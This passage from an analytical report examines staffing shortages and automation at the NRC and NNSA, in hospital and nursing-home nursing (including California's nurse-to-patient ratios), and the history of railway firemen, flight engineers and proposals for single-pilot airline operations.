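The NRC had given senators a different impression in August 2025. Asked how it had used the ADVANCE Act powers, it said it had made 27 hires "using direct hire authorities" since October 2024. If GAO is right, those hires must have relied on another legal authority.

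NRC officials told GAO that they needed to finish the reorganisation and assess the workforce before using all the powers. They were waiting for a new planning tool, which the agency had delayed several times and now expected to finish between October and December 2026. Waiting made some sense, because an employer that wants to pay only its essential staff more needs a defensible list of them, as at Diablo Canyon. But the NRC already knew that it was short of senior resident inspectors and had been advertising for them since April 2025.

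In June 2025, the agency described a planning method in which managers estimate how many licence amendments, inspections and other tasks are coming, and how many hours each will take from staff in each speciality. They then compare the total with the staff they have. The agency also expects 80% of an employee's time to go to work that managers can track.

Suppose the NRC expects 30 licence amendments next year, each needing 200 hours of review by a cooling specialist. A specialist who works 1,800 hours a year and spends 80% of that time on these reviews has 1,440 hours a year for them, so the 6,000 hours of work require 4.2 people. If the agency assumes that AI will save a quarter of the time, it needs only 3.1. If it plans for three specialists and AI doesn't save that time, the team will be short by more than one person, and a replacement may take years to become as capable as the one who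 left.

The NRC has misjudged its workload before. Its staff grew from 3,100 in 2005 to nearly 4,000 in fiscal 2011 to handle an expected wave of new plants (Government Executive, 2017). Cheap natural gas and the Fukushima accident ended that expectation, and by January 2022 its staff had fallen to 2,686. In 2017, GAO criticised the agency for not allowing for the time it takes to hire or develop people with the right skills.

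Later warnings came from the agency's own auditors. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Strategic Workforce Planning Process* recommended in 2022 that managers receive specific methods for estimating changes in workload and ranking workforce gaps. In April 2026, the NRC replied that it was still developing plans to act on an outside evaluation completed two years earlier. In a separate audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found the agency's hiring data incomplete and unreliable. The NRC has struggled to establish how many people it needs, whereas the FAA forecast its losses accurately but then hired too few people.

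GAO recommended that the NRC deal with the unused powers and the unfinished tool. It also found that the agency had a plan for using the powers but no measures of whether they improved hiring or retention. Officials and most stakeholders agreed that the powers would help but were unsure whether they would be enough.

GAO had raised a similar point in June, when it asked the NRC to evaluate its incentives for hard-to-fill jobs in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the agency's chairman. According to the letter, the NRC had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025, but it had eventually implemented every recommendation GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government.

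### Faster reviews with fewer people

The agency's leaders argue that it is doing more with fewer people. Chairman Ho Nieh told the May 2026 briefing that staff had achieved "incredible results" over the previous year. In June, Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, said AI was shortening its reviews, by months according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). Even Crowell, who called the growing workload "unsustainable", saw clear gains in efficiency.

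Some of these gains are plausible. At the June 2025 briefing, managers described reviewers who spent hours in meetings unconnected to their cases, and cutting those hours would speed up reviews without reducing safety. According to the agency's own data, the average time to hire also fell, from 159 days in 2023 to 137 in 2024 and 53 by May 2026. But the latest figure covers only outside candidates, and the NRC had been filling very few posts.

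A shorter review is harder to interpret. It may be shorter because software found the relevant documents sooner, because reviewers asked the company fewer questions, or because the agency moved people over from inspection. Each of these could save the same number of days but affect safety very differently. The NRC could check by giving a sample of finished reviews to a second team and counting the errors the first team missed.

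Review times do not measure inspectors' work, which has no single finishing date. The number of problems found is also ambiguous, because a fall can mean that plants are safer or that fewer people are looking. One fair test would compare plants that lost a senior resident inspector in 2025 with similar plants that did not, by counting the long-standing faults that visiting specialists later found at each. In July 2025 the NRC set out improvements to its inspection programmes, and these changes will make comparisons with earlier years less reliable.

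Crowell told senators that he feared a rapid shift towards licensing would take people and money away from oversight. The incentives point that way, because a developer waiting for a licence will complain about a missed deadline, while a plant operator has no reason to complain about a skipped inspection. Commissioners also disagreed over how much to spend on staff in 2027, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC commissioners offer differing views on fiscal 2027 staff budgeting* (2026). The agency had asked for $892.3 million in total.

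The NRC is still testing how far automated tools can improve its work. The tools are most likely to help where an experienced reviewer can quickly tell whether the output is right. Reviewers learn to do this through years of doing reviews by hand, and many of those who could do it have retired. The agency's main scheme for graduates, which lasts 18 months, was due to take 30 apprentices in July 2026, its largest group so far. A workforce of about 2,400 with 7% attrition loses roughly 170 people a year, so the scheme can replace fewer than a fifth of them. If the apprentices learn mostly by checking software drafts, they will also get less of the practice that Bainbridge thought a supervisor needs.

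### Lost oversight at the nuclear weapons agency

The NRC's critics mostly warn that oversight could weaken. At the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the country's nuclear weapons, GAO found that staff cuts had already led the agency to reduce its oversight of the security of nuclear material, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026).

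The NNSA's federal staff do not license private companies but supervise about 70,000 contractors who maintain nuclear weapons and work to prevent their spread. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that this federal workforce fell by 236 from a peak of 1,991, a loss of 11.9% in about a year and a half. Each remaining employee has about 40 contractors to oversee, up from 35. Much as at the NRC, the workforce shrank because the agency hired very few people and many employees retired or resigned. The decline came when the NNSA had its largest workload since the Cold War. The agency had also stopped planning how many people it would need, in response to presidential directives.

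## Hospital and nursing-home nurses

The United States has far more licensed nurses than working ones, and hospitals and nurses disagree about why. The American Hospital Association's *2026 Health Care Workforce Scan* (2025) describes "persistent staffing shortages" and cites a projection of 64,000 fewer nurses by 2030. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, argues in *There is No Nurse Shortage* (2026) that there are enough registered nurses but too few who will accept the conditions hospitals offer. The hospitals' view implies that the country should train more nurses, but if the union is right, many of the new ones will leave too.

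### Who the missing nurses are

The union counts 4.91 million active registered-nurse licences in May 2025 and 3.76 million employed registered nurses, but the gap of 1.15 million overstates how many could come back. The federal employment figure leaves out nurse practitioners, nurse anaesthetists and nurse midwives, who normally also hold a registered nurse's licence. *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025), from HRSA, the federal agency that forecasts health staffing, projects about 580,000 full-time equivalents in those three jobs by 2028. Subtracting them leaves roughly 570,000 people. Becker's Hospital Review's *40% of nurses eye exit by 2029* cites a national survey in which 88% of licences belonged to people in work in 2024, which would leave about 590,000 who were not.

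Nearly 60,000 registered nurses living in California were not working in nursing in 2024, and the California Board of Registered Nursing found that half of them were 65 or over.

*Organizational Factors to Reattract Nurses to Hospital Employment* (Lasater, McHugh and Muir, 2026) provides the best evidence on who might return. It reports a survey of 4,043 nurses in ten states who had left a hospital job within five years and no longer worked in health care. More than half had retired, and only about one in six of those thought they might come back, although 37% had retired earlier than planned. Two-thirds of those who were neither retired nor working said they were likely to return. About 26% of the full sample had not retired and were likely to return.

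That share of 580,000 people would be about 150,000 nurses, close to one estimate of the current hospital shortage, 158,600. The real number is probably lower, because people who left more than five years ago are less likely to return, but the union's argument still holds with the corrected figures.

Of the 1,778 nurses who had not retired, 65% said adequate staffing would make them more likely to return, 59% chose flexible schedules and 59% chose better pay and benefits. National Nurses United wrongly quotes the 65% as if it came from all 4,000 respondents. Nurses could choose as many answers as they liked, so the survey doesn't measure how much pay they would give up for an easier shift. Puzzlingly, 8% said they wanted a nursing job but could not find one.

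Geography may explain some of that. HRSA projects a national shortage of 8% in 2028 and 3% in 2038, but the 2028 shortage is 24% outside metropolitan areas and 5% inside them. By 2038 it expects California to be 22% short and Wyoming to have 79% more nurses than it needs. These projections assume that nurses keep graduating, working and leaving at past rates, so they would not reflect any improvement in conditions.

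In 2025, 192,915 US-educated candidates passed the nursing licensing examination on their first attempt, 23% more than in 2016. Nursing shows no sign yet of the fall in recruitment that Salman found among truck drivers, though most of these candidates chose the profession several years ago.

### How many leave

The most detailed figures on departures come from NSI Nursing Solutions' *2026 NSI National Health Care Retention & RN Staffing Report* (2026), a survey of 527 hospitals employing 262,405 registered nurses. NSI recruits nurses for hospitals, so it has an interest in making turnover look expensive. The survey found that 17.6% of hospital nurses left their employer in 2025, up from 16.4% in 2024 but below the 27.1% of 2021.

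That is two and a half times the 7.0% rate among staff in nuclear plant operations, but the comparison makes the nuclear plants look better than they should, because a nurse who moves to a hospital across town counts as a departure despite still working as a nurse. Nurses' training is general in Becker's sense, and their licence isn't tied to one employer as a reactor operator's is. The hospitals lost about 324,000 nurses in 2025 and hired about 378,000, many of them presumably from one another.

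In hospitals, 8.6% of budgeted nursing posts were empty. NSI calls this the lowest rate of the decade, but it changed its formula this year, so the drop from 9.6% may not be real.

Nurses who leave tend to leave early. Within a year, 22.7% of newly hired nurses had left, and half of all nurses who left had been at the hospital for less than two years. Unlike the FAA's failed trainees, these nurses already have a licence and can work elsewhere.

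Hospitals and nurses give different reasons for why nurses leave. When NSI asked hospitals why nurses resigned, personal issues, relocation and retirement came first, and workload came tenth. Nurses in the Lasater survey put staffing at the top. Neither answer is fully reliable. A nurse who needs a reference has little reason to criticise the ward when resigning, and a former nurse who sees "adequate staffing" on a list will probably tick it.

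Turnover rates by ward suggest that workload only partly explains why nurses leave. Turnover was 17.6% in critical care, where nurses usually have two or three patients each, and 18.1% on medical-surgical wards, where they have many more. The highest rates were in behavioural health (22.5%) and emergency departments (20.7%). Violence may be one reason. In a 2024 report by National Nurses United, 82% of nurses had experienced workplace violence in the past year, and 19% had changed or left a job because of it.

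Surveys of nurses' intentions produce more alarming numbers. In the *2024 Study Highlights* from NCSBN, the national body of nursing regulators, 40% of registered nurses planned to leave the profession within five years. NCSBN drew random samples by post and email, added nurses from its licence-notification system, and weighted the 744,714 replies by state, age and gender. About 22% of all nurses planned to retire and 18% planned to leave for other reasons. That 18% is less than 4% a year over five years, and NCSBN calls intention to leave "more informative than predictive". The median age of nurses rose from 46 to 50 in two years, partly because experienced nurses came back after the pandemic. Some of the reserve has therefore already returned and may soon retire again.

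Nurses on medical-surgical wards in Pennsylvania had an average of 6.0 patients in 2024, up from 5.7 before the pandemic, according to HealthExec's *Post-COVID, nurses still ‘lack confidence in management’*. A talk published by NCSBN (2026) reported that one in five hospital nurses in the state planned to leave their employer within a year, and that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 27% higher odds of planning to leave. For a nurse with a 20% chance of planning to leave, one more patient would correspond to a chance of about 24%.

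*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 32% of nurses at for-profit hospitals intended to leave, compared with 19% at nonprofit ones. Surgical patients' 30-day mortality was also 0.48 percentage points higher at the for-profit hospitals, and the study attributed 45% of that difference to staffing.

### California's ratios

California passed a law in 1999 that required the state health department to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for each type of hospital ward. The ratios took effect in January 2004. The regulation, *Nursing Service Staff* (2003), limits how many patients a nurse may have at one time, and later tightened some of the limits.

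| Ward | Most patients per nurse in 2004 | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care, recovery from anaesthesia, active labour | 2 | – |
| Step-down (between intensive and ordinary care) | 4 | 3 from 2008 |
| Children's wards, emergency departments | 4 | – |
| Telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) | 5 | 4 from 2008 |
| Specialty care | 5 | 4 from 2008 |
| Medical-surgical | 6 | 5 from 2005 |
| Psychiatric | 6 | – |

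Emergency departments have stricter limits for the sickest patients, allowing each nurse two in critical care or one in critical trauma. In November 2004, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration suspended the change to medical-surgical wards due in 2005, but a Sacramento court overturned the suspension the following March.

Hospitals may not average the number of patients per nurse across a shift or a ward. A medical-surgical ward with 30 patients needs six nurses, and when the thirty-first arrives it needs a seventh. The limits also apply during breaks. If six nurses each take an hour off during a twelve-hour shift, the ward needs six hours of cover. A manager may provide it, but otherwise managers count toward the required staffing only while caring for patients. Up to half the nurses on most wards may be licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses.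 Unpredictable emergencies are exempt, but the hospital has to show that it promptly tried to restore the required staffing.

Fines are $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, according to the California Hospital Association (2025). A twelve-hour shift by an employed nurse costs about $714 with benefits, by NSI's figures, so a first fine equals the cost of about 21 shifts. A hospital that expected the state to catch fewer than one violation in 21 would save money by breaking the rule. California had cited 32 hospitals for breaking the ratios since 2020, according to Periop Leader (2025). That could mean most hospitals comply or that inspectors rarely look.

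Some nurses have negotiated stricter limits than the state requires. UNAC/UHCP's *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*, a union's guide for its members, lists a limit of four patients per nurse on medical-surgical wards, compared with the state's five. The lower limit apparently applies to hospitals run by Kaiser, a health insurer and hospital group. In December 2025 the state was drafting ratios for psychiatric hospitals that would allow up to six adult patients per nurse.

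### Comparing California with other states

Much of the case for the ratios comes from comparing California with states without them. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) used 2006 survey answers from 22,336 hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

| | California | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
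| Average patients per medical-surgical nurse | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Nurses who called their workload reasonable | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| Nurses with high burnout | 29% | 34% | 36% |
| Nurses dissatisfied with their job | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Rise in a surgical patient's odds of death for each extra patient per nurse | 13% | 10% | 6% |

In California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, hospitals where more nurses worked within California's limits on patients per nurse had fewer nurses looking for another job. Aiken and colleagues calculated that New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer surgical deaths, and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer, if their nurses' average workloads had matched California's.

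Those percentages are predictions of what would happen if workloads fell, based on differences between hospitals within each state. They do not come from comparing deaths in California with deaths elsewhere, and raw mortality among surgical patients was just under 1% in all three states. The researchers adjusted for patients' illnesses and for hospitals' size, technology and teaching status, but well-staffed hospitals may also have better surgeons or managers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causality.

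Their data also contain no figures from before 2004. More than half of California's hospitals already met the ratios when the law passed, and about half of the nurses surveyed there said their ratios had not changed. So some of California's advantage may predate the law.

National Nurses United cites a 2015 survey in which California hospitals had a median nurse turnover of 3.2%, compared with 8.7% in New York, 16.2% in Florida and 21.9% in Texas. In the union's own figures, California's vacancy rate was higher than New York's (6.9% against 5.9%), although the union says California's was lower. The turnover gap is also suspiciously large. NSI found turnover of 18.4% in 2025 across thirteen western states including California, slightly above the national average. California's turnover could still be well below its neighbours', but NSI gives no separate figure for the state.

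### Following hospitals over time

Studies that follow the same hospitals before and after the law are a better test of what the ratios caused. Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, compared California hospitals that had too few nurses before the law with those that already had enough. Any other statewide change in nursing should have affected both groups alike. As a check, Raja repeated the comparison in intensive care, where the state had required one nurse for every two patients since the 1970s, and found little effect.

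The law added 58 minutes of nursing time per patient per day, or about 21%, on the medical-surgical wards of understaffed hospitals. Roughly 39 of those minutes came from registered nurses and the rest mostly from vocational nurses. Heart-attack patients went home 5% sooner and were no more likely to return within 30 days, so hospitals were probably not discharging them too early. Deaths in hospital among these patients did not change.

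That last result does not refute Aiken and colleagues, who studied surgical patients. Raja also points out that the sickest patients tend to die in intensive care, where the law changed nothing. But the result does not support the claim that the mandate saved lives.

Earlier before-and-after studies were no more conclusive. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared California with twelve other states between 2000 and 2006 and found that staffing rose faster in California. Relative to the trend in the other states, fewer patients died from treatable complications in some California hospitals, but more caught infections from their care in others. Rates of respiratory failure and of sepsis after surgery did not differ significantly. Raja suggests that these studies stopped too soon, because new nurses need time to become good at the job. The reduction in heart-attack patients'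 stays grew from a statistically insignificant 2.6% in the first year to 6.9% after three years.

The effect on pay is also unclear. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found nurses' wages grew faster in California than in other states after the law, though a general shortage of nurses could also explain this. Raja found that average nurse pay at the understaffed hospitals fell by 3.3% relative to the others, probably because the understaffed hospitals hired younger nurses at the bottom of the pay scale. California's nurses earned an average of $133,339 in 2024, while the national median was $88,000. Part of that gap comes from living costs and from comparing an average with a median. High pay may be keeping people in California's hospitals as much as the ratios are.

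These studies measured staffing, pay and patients' health but not resignations. Aiken and colleagues mention one survey in which California nurses became more satisfied between 2004 and 2006, but a rise in one state could have other causes. The claim that ratios keep nurses in their jobs is therefore based on comparisons between states and on what nurses say. Two-thirds of the California nurses in the 2006 survey believed the law had made nurses more likely to stay, as did 49% of nurse executives, who had less reason to like the law.

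### Cost and closed beds

Hospitals object that ratios cost too much and force them to close beds. Raja's results partly support this objection. The wage bill per patient per day rose by 9% on the affected wards, and those hospitals cut their medical-surgical capacity by 16 beds, or 14%. Unlike a reactor, which has to stop if it lacks the required operators, a hospital can meet its ratio by treating fewer patients.

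Both effects were smaller than they sound. Nurses' pay made up 28% of the cost of these wards and 73% of all wages, so a 9% rise in wages added roughly 3.5% to total costs. Bed use rose to only 64% after the cuts, so more than a third of the remaining beds were empty on an average day. But averages hide busy days, as they do in air traffic control, and a hospital with 16 fewer beds will fill up sooner in a bad flu season.

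*Mandatory nurse staffing ratios and hospital quality* (Healthcare Economist, 2009) quotes an earlier study that could not link the ratios to changes in hospital finances. Whether hospitals can afford the ratios is still disputed. The California Hospital Association says that more than half of the state's hospitals lose money every day, while state data put the industry's net income at $11.5 billion in 2024. These figures can both be true if a minority of hospitals make the profits. Federal cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, could take $30 billion a year from the state. Poor hospitals might then have to close wards to comply with ratios that rich hospitals can easily meet.

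A simple example suggests that lower turnover covers only a small part of the cost of ratios, though supporters often say it will cover all of it. A ward with 30 patients that moves from six patients per nurse to five needs six nurses on duty instead of five. Keeping that extra post filled day and night takes about five full-time nurses, who cost about $124,000 each with benefits, or $618,000 in total.

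| | Six patients per nurse | Five patients per nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses employed | 25 | 30 |
| Share who leave each year | 18.1% | 9.05% |
| Nurses who leave each year | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Cost of replacing them, at $60,090 each | $272,000 | $163,000 |

Even if turnover halved, the ward would save $109,000, less than a fifth of the cost of the extra nurses. NSI is a recruitment firm, so its $60,090 estimate is unlikely to be too low. Better care has to justify the rest of the cost.

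The ratios also increase the number of nurses California needs. The state has had them for more than twenty years, yet nearly 60% of its counties face a nursing shortage, according to KFF Health News' *California’s Nursing Shortage Is Getting Worse. Front-Line Workers Blame Management*. A limit on patients per nurse can make the job more attractive but still leave posts unfilled if it creates posts faster than it attracts nurses.

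### The federal rule for nursing homes

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, adopted the first national minimum for nursing hours per resident in nursing homes. The rule required at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides (GIV Healthcare, *CMS repeals 2024 nursing home staffing mandate*). It also required a registered nurse to be on site at all times.

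A home with 100 residents would have needed 55 hours of registered nursing a day, or about eleven full-time nurses. The older federal standard requires a registered nurse on duty for only eight consecutive hours a day, plus a full-time director of nursing. In homes with fewer than 44 residents, the round-the-clock requirement would have been harder to meet than the per-resident one, because 0.55 hours per resident adds up to less than 24 hours a day. These homes would have needed about five registered nurses to keep one in the building at all times.

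California's experience suggests how many homes would have complied with the federal minimum. In 2018 the state adopted a similar one, with 2.4 hours from aides and 3.5 in total. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, found that total staffing rose by 4.8% compared with neighbouring states. Even then, about 90% of homes met the total but only about 70% met the aide requirement. At least three in ten California homes would therefore have failed the later federal standard for aides, which was slightly higher. The share would probably have been larger in states that had never set such a standard.

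Aides were the hardest part of the rule to meet because they had to supply 70% of the required hours and are difficult to keep. In the hospitals NSI surveyed, 32.5% of nursing assistants left in 2025, almost twice the rate for registered nurses. The rule set the number of hours, but nursing homes would still have had to find the money to attract people to work them.

The rule ended in stages:

| Date | Event |
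|---|---|
| May 2024 | CMS adopts the rule |
| April 2025 | A federal court strikes it down |
| July 2025 | Congress bars enforcement until 30 September 2034 |
| 2 December 2025 | The health department announces the repeal |
| 3 December 2025 | The repeal appears in the Federal Register |
| 2 February 2026 | The repeal takes effect |

Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that Republican-led states and industry groups had sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes. MacEachern (2025), in *RIP*, reports the court's decision and the return to the eight-hour standard. In *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, the law firm Manatt calls Congress's ban a ten-year moratorium, but the ban lasts a little over nine years. The rule was already unenforceable when CMS issued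 its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). The repeal still matters because a future government that wants a minimum will have to write a new rule instead of waiting for the ban to expire.

Two parts of the 2024 rule remain. Nursing homes must still assess what staff their residents need, and states must report how much of their Medicaid spending on nursing homes goes to the people who provide care. State staffing minimums also remain in effect, and 39 states had one in 2021.

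The federal health department presented the repeal as a way to protect care in rural and tribal areas (HHS, 2025). HRSA's forecast of a 24% shortage of registered nurses outside metropolitan areas gives that argument some support, since a rural nursing home that could not hire might have had to turn residents away. But the repeal also applies to city homes that could have hired. An exemption for places with a proven shortage would have been narrower.

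California's hospital ratios started under better conditions than the federal nursing-home minimum. The state legislature ordered the ratios, hospitals had more than four years to prepare, and over half already complied. A federal agency set the nursing-home minimum, and the next administration opposed it.

### Software on the ward

Hospitals now look to technology as well as recruitment to cope with short staffing, and the American Hospital Association lists technology governance among the issues hospitals are working on. National Nurses United says nurses don't need "empty promises of technological efficiency". The effect on nurses depends largely on who gets the time that technology saves.

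Documentation tools draft nurses' notes, a task many nurses would gladly give up. Suppose a tool saves each nurse 30 minutes in a twelve-hour shift. Five nurses would together save 2.5 hours. If each nurse has five patients, each patient gets 2.4 hours of care, so the time saved is enough for one more patient. A hospital in a state without staffing ratios could add that patient and leave the nurses as busy as before. A California ward already at its limit could not, so its nurses would keep the time. A ratio therefore makes such a tool more likely to improve the job, but it also gives the hospital less financial reason to buy one.

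Remote monitoring is harder to classify. A nurse at a screen could watch heart rhythms or handle admission paperwork for several wards, which might suit experienced nurses who can no longer manage twelve hours on their feet. But California counts only nurses who provide direct patient care toward its staffing ratios, and each ward must have a registered nurse present on every shift. A remote nurse could probably help the staff on a ward but not replace one of them. It is also hard to stay attentive while watching screens for long periods, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms.

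Triage, deciding which patients need help first, depends heavily on judgement. A program might rank patients by their symptoms and vital signs, but a nurse can also notice that someone looks worse than their vital signs indicate. California requires emergency departments to assign a registered nurse to triage and does not count that nurse towards the required nurse-to-patient ratio. Hospitals there can use software to advise the triage nurse, but not to replace them.

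Staffing software decides how many nurses a ward gets, so nurses have the strongest reason to want a say in it. California's regulation already gives them one. Beyond the fixed ratios, hospitals must add staff according to a "patient classification system", which scores how much care each patient needs. The scores must reflect a registered nurse's assessment. A committee must review the system every year, and at least half its members must be registered nurses who care for patients directly. If the committee finds that the system mismeasures patients' needs, the hospital has thirty days to correct it. The regulation long predates current AI, but the same terms would work for an algorithm that predicts staffing.

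Newer state laws protect the title of nurse. In 2025 Oregon barred software from using it, and California banned AI products from implying that a licensed person is providing care when none is. These laws should stop patients from being misled, but they do not require hospitals to employ nurses, and they do not settle what happens when a nurse disagrees with an algorithm's output.

A right to override the algorithm would deal with that disagreement, and a union could negotiate for it, much as UNAC/UHCP's members appear to have done for stricter ratios. Nurses would need protection from discipline when they use the right, because a nurse who expects to be blamed for a wrong override will usually follow the machine. There would also need to be enough staff, because a nurse who misses a change in a patient's condition has no reason to question the software. In the 2006 survey, 33% of California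 nurses said their workload caused them to miss such changes, compared with 41% in New Jersey.

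## Train crews, flight engineers and track inspectors

Railways, airlines and their unions have argued for most of a century about whether certain jobs are needed at all, whereas hospitals and nurses argue only about how many nurses a ward needs. Unions tend to say the disputed jobs keep the public safe, while employers tend to say they mainly keep union members employed. Both sides have money at stake, and both can be sincere. Two of these jobs, locomotive fireman and flight engineer, have since disappeared, which provides some evidence about who was right.

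### Firemen on diesel trains

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire while the driver ran the train. A diesel has no fire to feed, but in 1937 the firemen's union won a national agreement that put firemen on most diesels. The railways gave up little by signing it, because they owned only 218 diesels at the time, compared with 43,624 steam locomotives, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985), by a panel that investigated a later round of the dispute. By 1960, however, diesels had replaced steam locomotives.

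A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. Time's *Railroads* reported that it recommended gradually removing more than 40,000 of them from freight trains and rail yards, but keeping firemen on fast passenger trains, where it thought they were needed for safety. The unions rejected the plan, and in August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to stop a national strike.

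The arbitrators rejected the common charge that firemen did nothing for their pay. But they decided that most freight trains could run safely without a fireman, partly because a brakeman usually also rode in the cab. Railways could remove 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, and the union could choose which 10% to keep. Length of service determined what happened to each fireman.

| Fireman's service | Treatment under the 1963 award |
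|---|---|
| Two years or less | Immediate dismissal with severance pay |
| More than two years, but no work in the last two | Dismissal without severance pay |
| More than two years, part-time | Choice of severance pay or a claim on the remaining jobs |
| Two to ten years | Job kept, unless the railway offered a comparable one with moving costs and five years of guaranteed earnings |
| More than ten years | Job kept until retirement or resignation |

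The railways removed about 18,000 posts in two years. They paid about $36 million in severance and found comparable jobs for 1,200 people, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co* (1968), a federal appeals court ruling on what would follow the award. The railways estimated that restoring the posts would have cost $233 million in 1969 alone. The whole severance bill equalled about eight weeks of that cost, so keeping people was much more expensive than paying them to leave. The roughly 20,000 firemen still at work cost $179 million a year, although some were on passenger trains, where nobody disputed the need for them.

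In 1970 the union tried to get the posts back, presenting statistical evidence that accident rates had risen as firemen left. The railways replied that the rise had little or nothing to do with firemen. *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970) sided with the railways. It found the new evidence "not sufficiently compelling", but it included no accident figures and did not explain what was wrong with the union's. The case that removing firemen did no harm therefore rests more on agreement among several panels than on numbers anyone can check.

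The union had more success when it told the board that cutting firemen's jobs had left the railways short of drivers, because firemen had traditionally gone on to become drivers. A 1972 agreement turned the fireman's job, which had lost its original purpose, into a training post. Nobody could become a driver without first working as a fireman and completing the training programme, according to a summary by the United Transportation Union, which by then represented firemen.

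That lasted until 1985, when Emergency Board No. 208 recommended removing the remaining firemen by attrition and training drivers from among the other train crew. The firemen had kept the job going for 22 years after the first arbitrators decided that most trains did not need it. About 5,000 jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The firemen's committees had just voted down a national agreement, 46 to 43, because it would have sent the future of their jobs to arbitration again.

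### Why flight engineers left the cockpit

A flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Some smaller jets had flown without one since the mid-1960s. In 1980 the FAA approved the new DC-9-80 for a crew of two, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

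The three members had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the larger jets then in development. They set out their reasoning in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). ALPA argued that a third person relieved the pilots at busy moments, watched for other aircraft and could help if a pilot collapsed. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had taken over the engineer's work, and that a person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

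The task force compiled its own figures for American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980.

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. Three-person crews had the better record in the last row. McLucas and colleagues gave more weight to departures than to hours because most accidents happen near airports.

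Seventy-four of the 230 accidents were crew-related. The rates imply that about 23 of these involved two-person crews and 51 involved three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true crew-related rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to about 40% above it. The task force concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe", but its data support only the weaker claim that it found no difference.

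The task force also looked for signs that the third person helped. When three-person crews reported a near-collision that they had noticed in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. This is limited evidence for a third person, because each would be first about a third of the time if all three looked equally hard, and one of the pilots might have seen the aircraft a moment later. Two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did, but these reports were voluntary, and the task force had to infer the crew size.

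Two-person crews had a long record, with more than 19 million departures over 14 years. The task force also thought there were better ways to relieve an overloaded crew than adding a third person, such as keeping cabin problems and airline messages out of the cockpit at critical moments.

Flight engineers needed less protection than firemen because the decision covered new aircraft. About three-quarters of the American airline fleet still flew with three-person cockpit crews in 1980, and those jets generally needed an engineer until the airline retired them. Unlike most people facing automation, an engineer could use the age of the fleet to estimate how long the job would last.

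Airline flying became much safer over the following decades, as two-person cockpits became standard. Better aircraft, warning systems and training all contributed, so the improvement doesn't prove that the third person was unnecessary. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that removing engineers was dangerous. ALPA had once insisted on three people in the Boeing 737. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says the union accepted a crew of two only after rigorous testing had proved the idea safe, and the union now opposes reducing the crew to one.

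### One pilot at the controls

*Single-pilot airline operations* explains that international rules require at least two pilots on a large commercial aircraft. One proposed change would keep two pilots on board but let one rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. A more radical proposal would have a single pilot for the whole flight.

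Airlines might want the modest version because it would let them use fewer pilots on long flights. Suppose a twelve-hour flight carries three pilots, who take turns in two seats and spend eight hours each at the controls. If both seats had to be filled only for the first and last hours, two pilots could fly the same route with seven hours each at the controls, but each would spend five of those hours there alone.

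The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied both proposals and paused the work in June 2025. It found that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to a two-person crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) was part of the research. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks that today's technology could not adequately reduce: the pilot becoming incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and having no colleague to check each action.

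The words "rules out" in that headline are too strong. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before it reconsiders the rules, EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide autonomous backup. Manufacturers could eventually build cockpits that do all of this. A young pilot can conclude that the co-pilot's job is secure for now, but not for a whole career.

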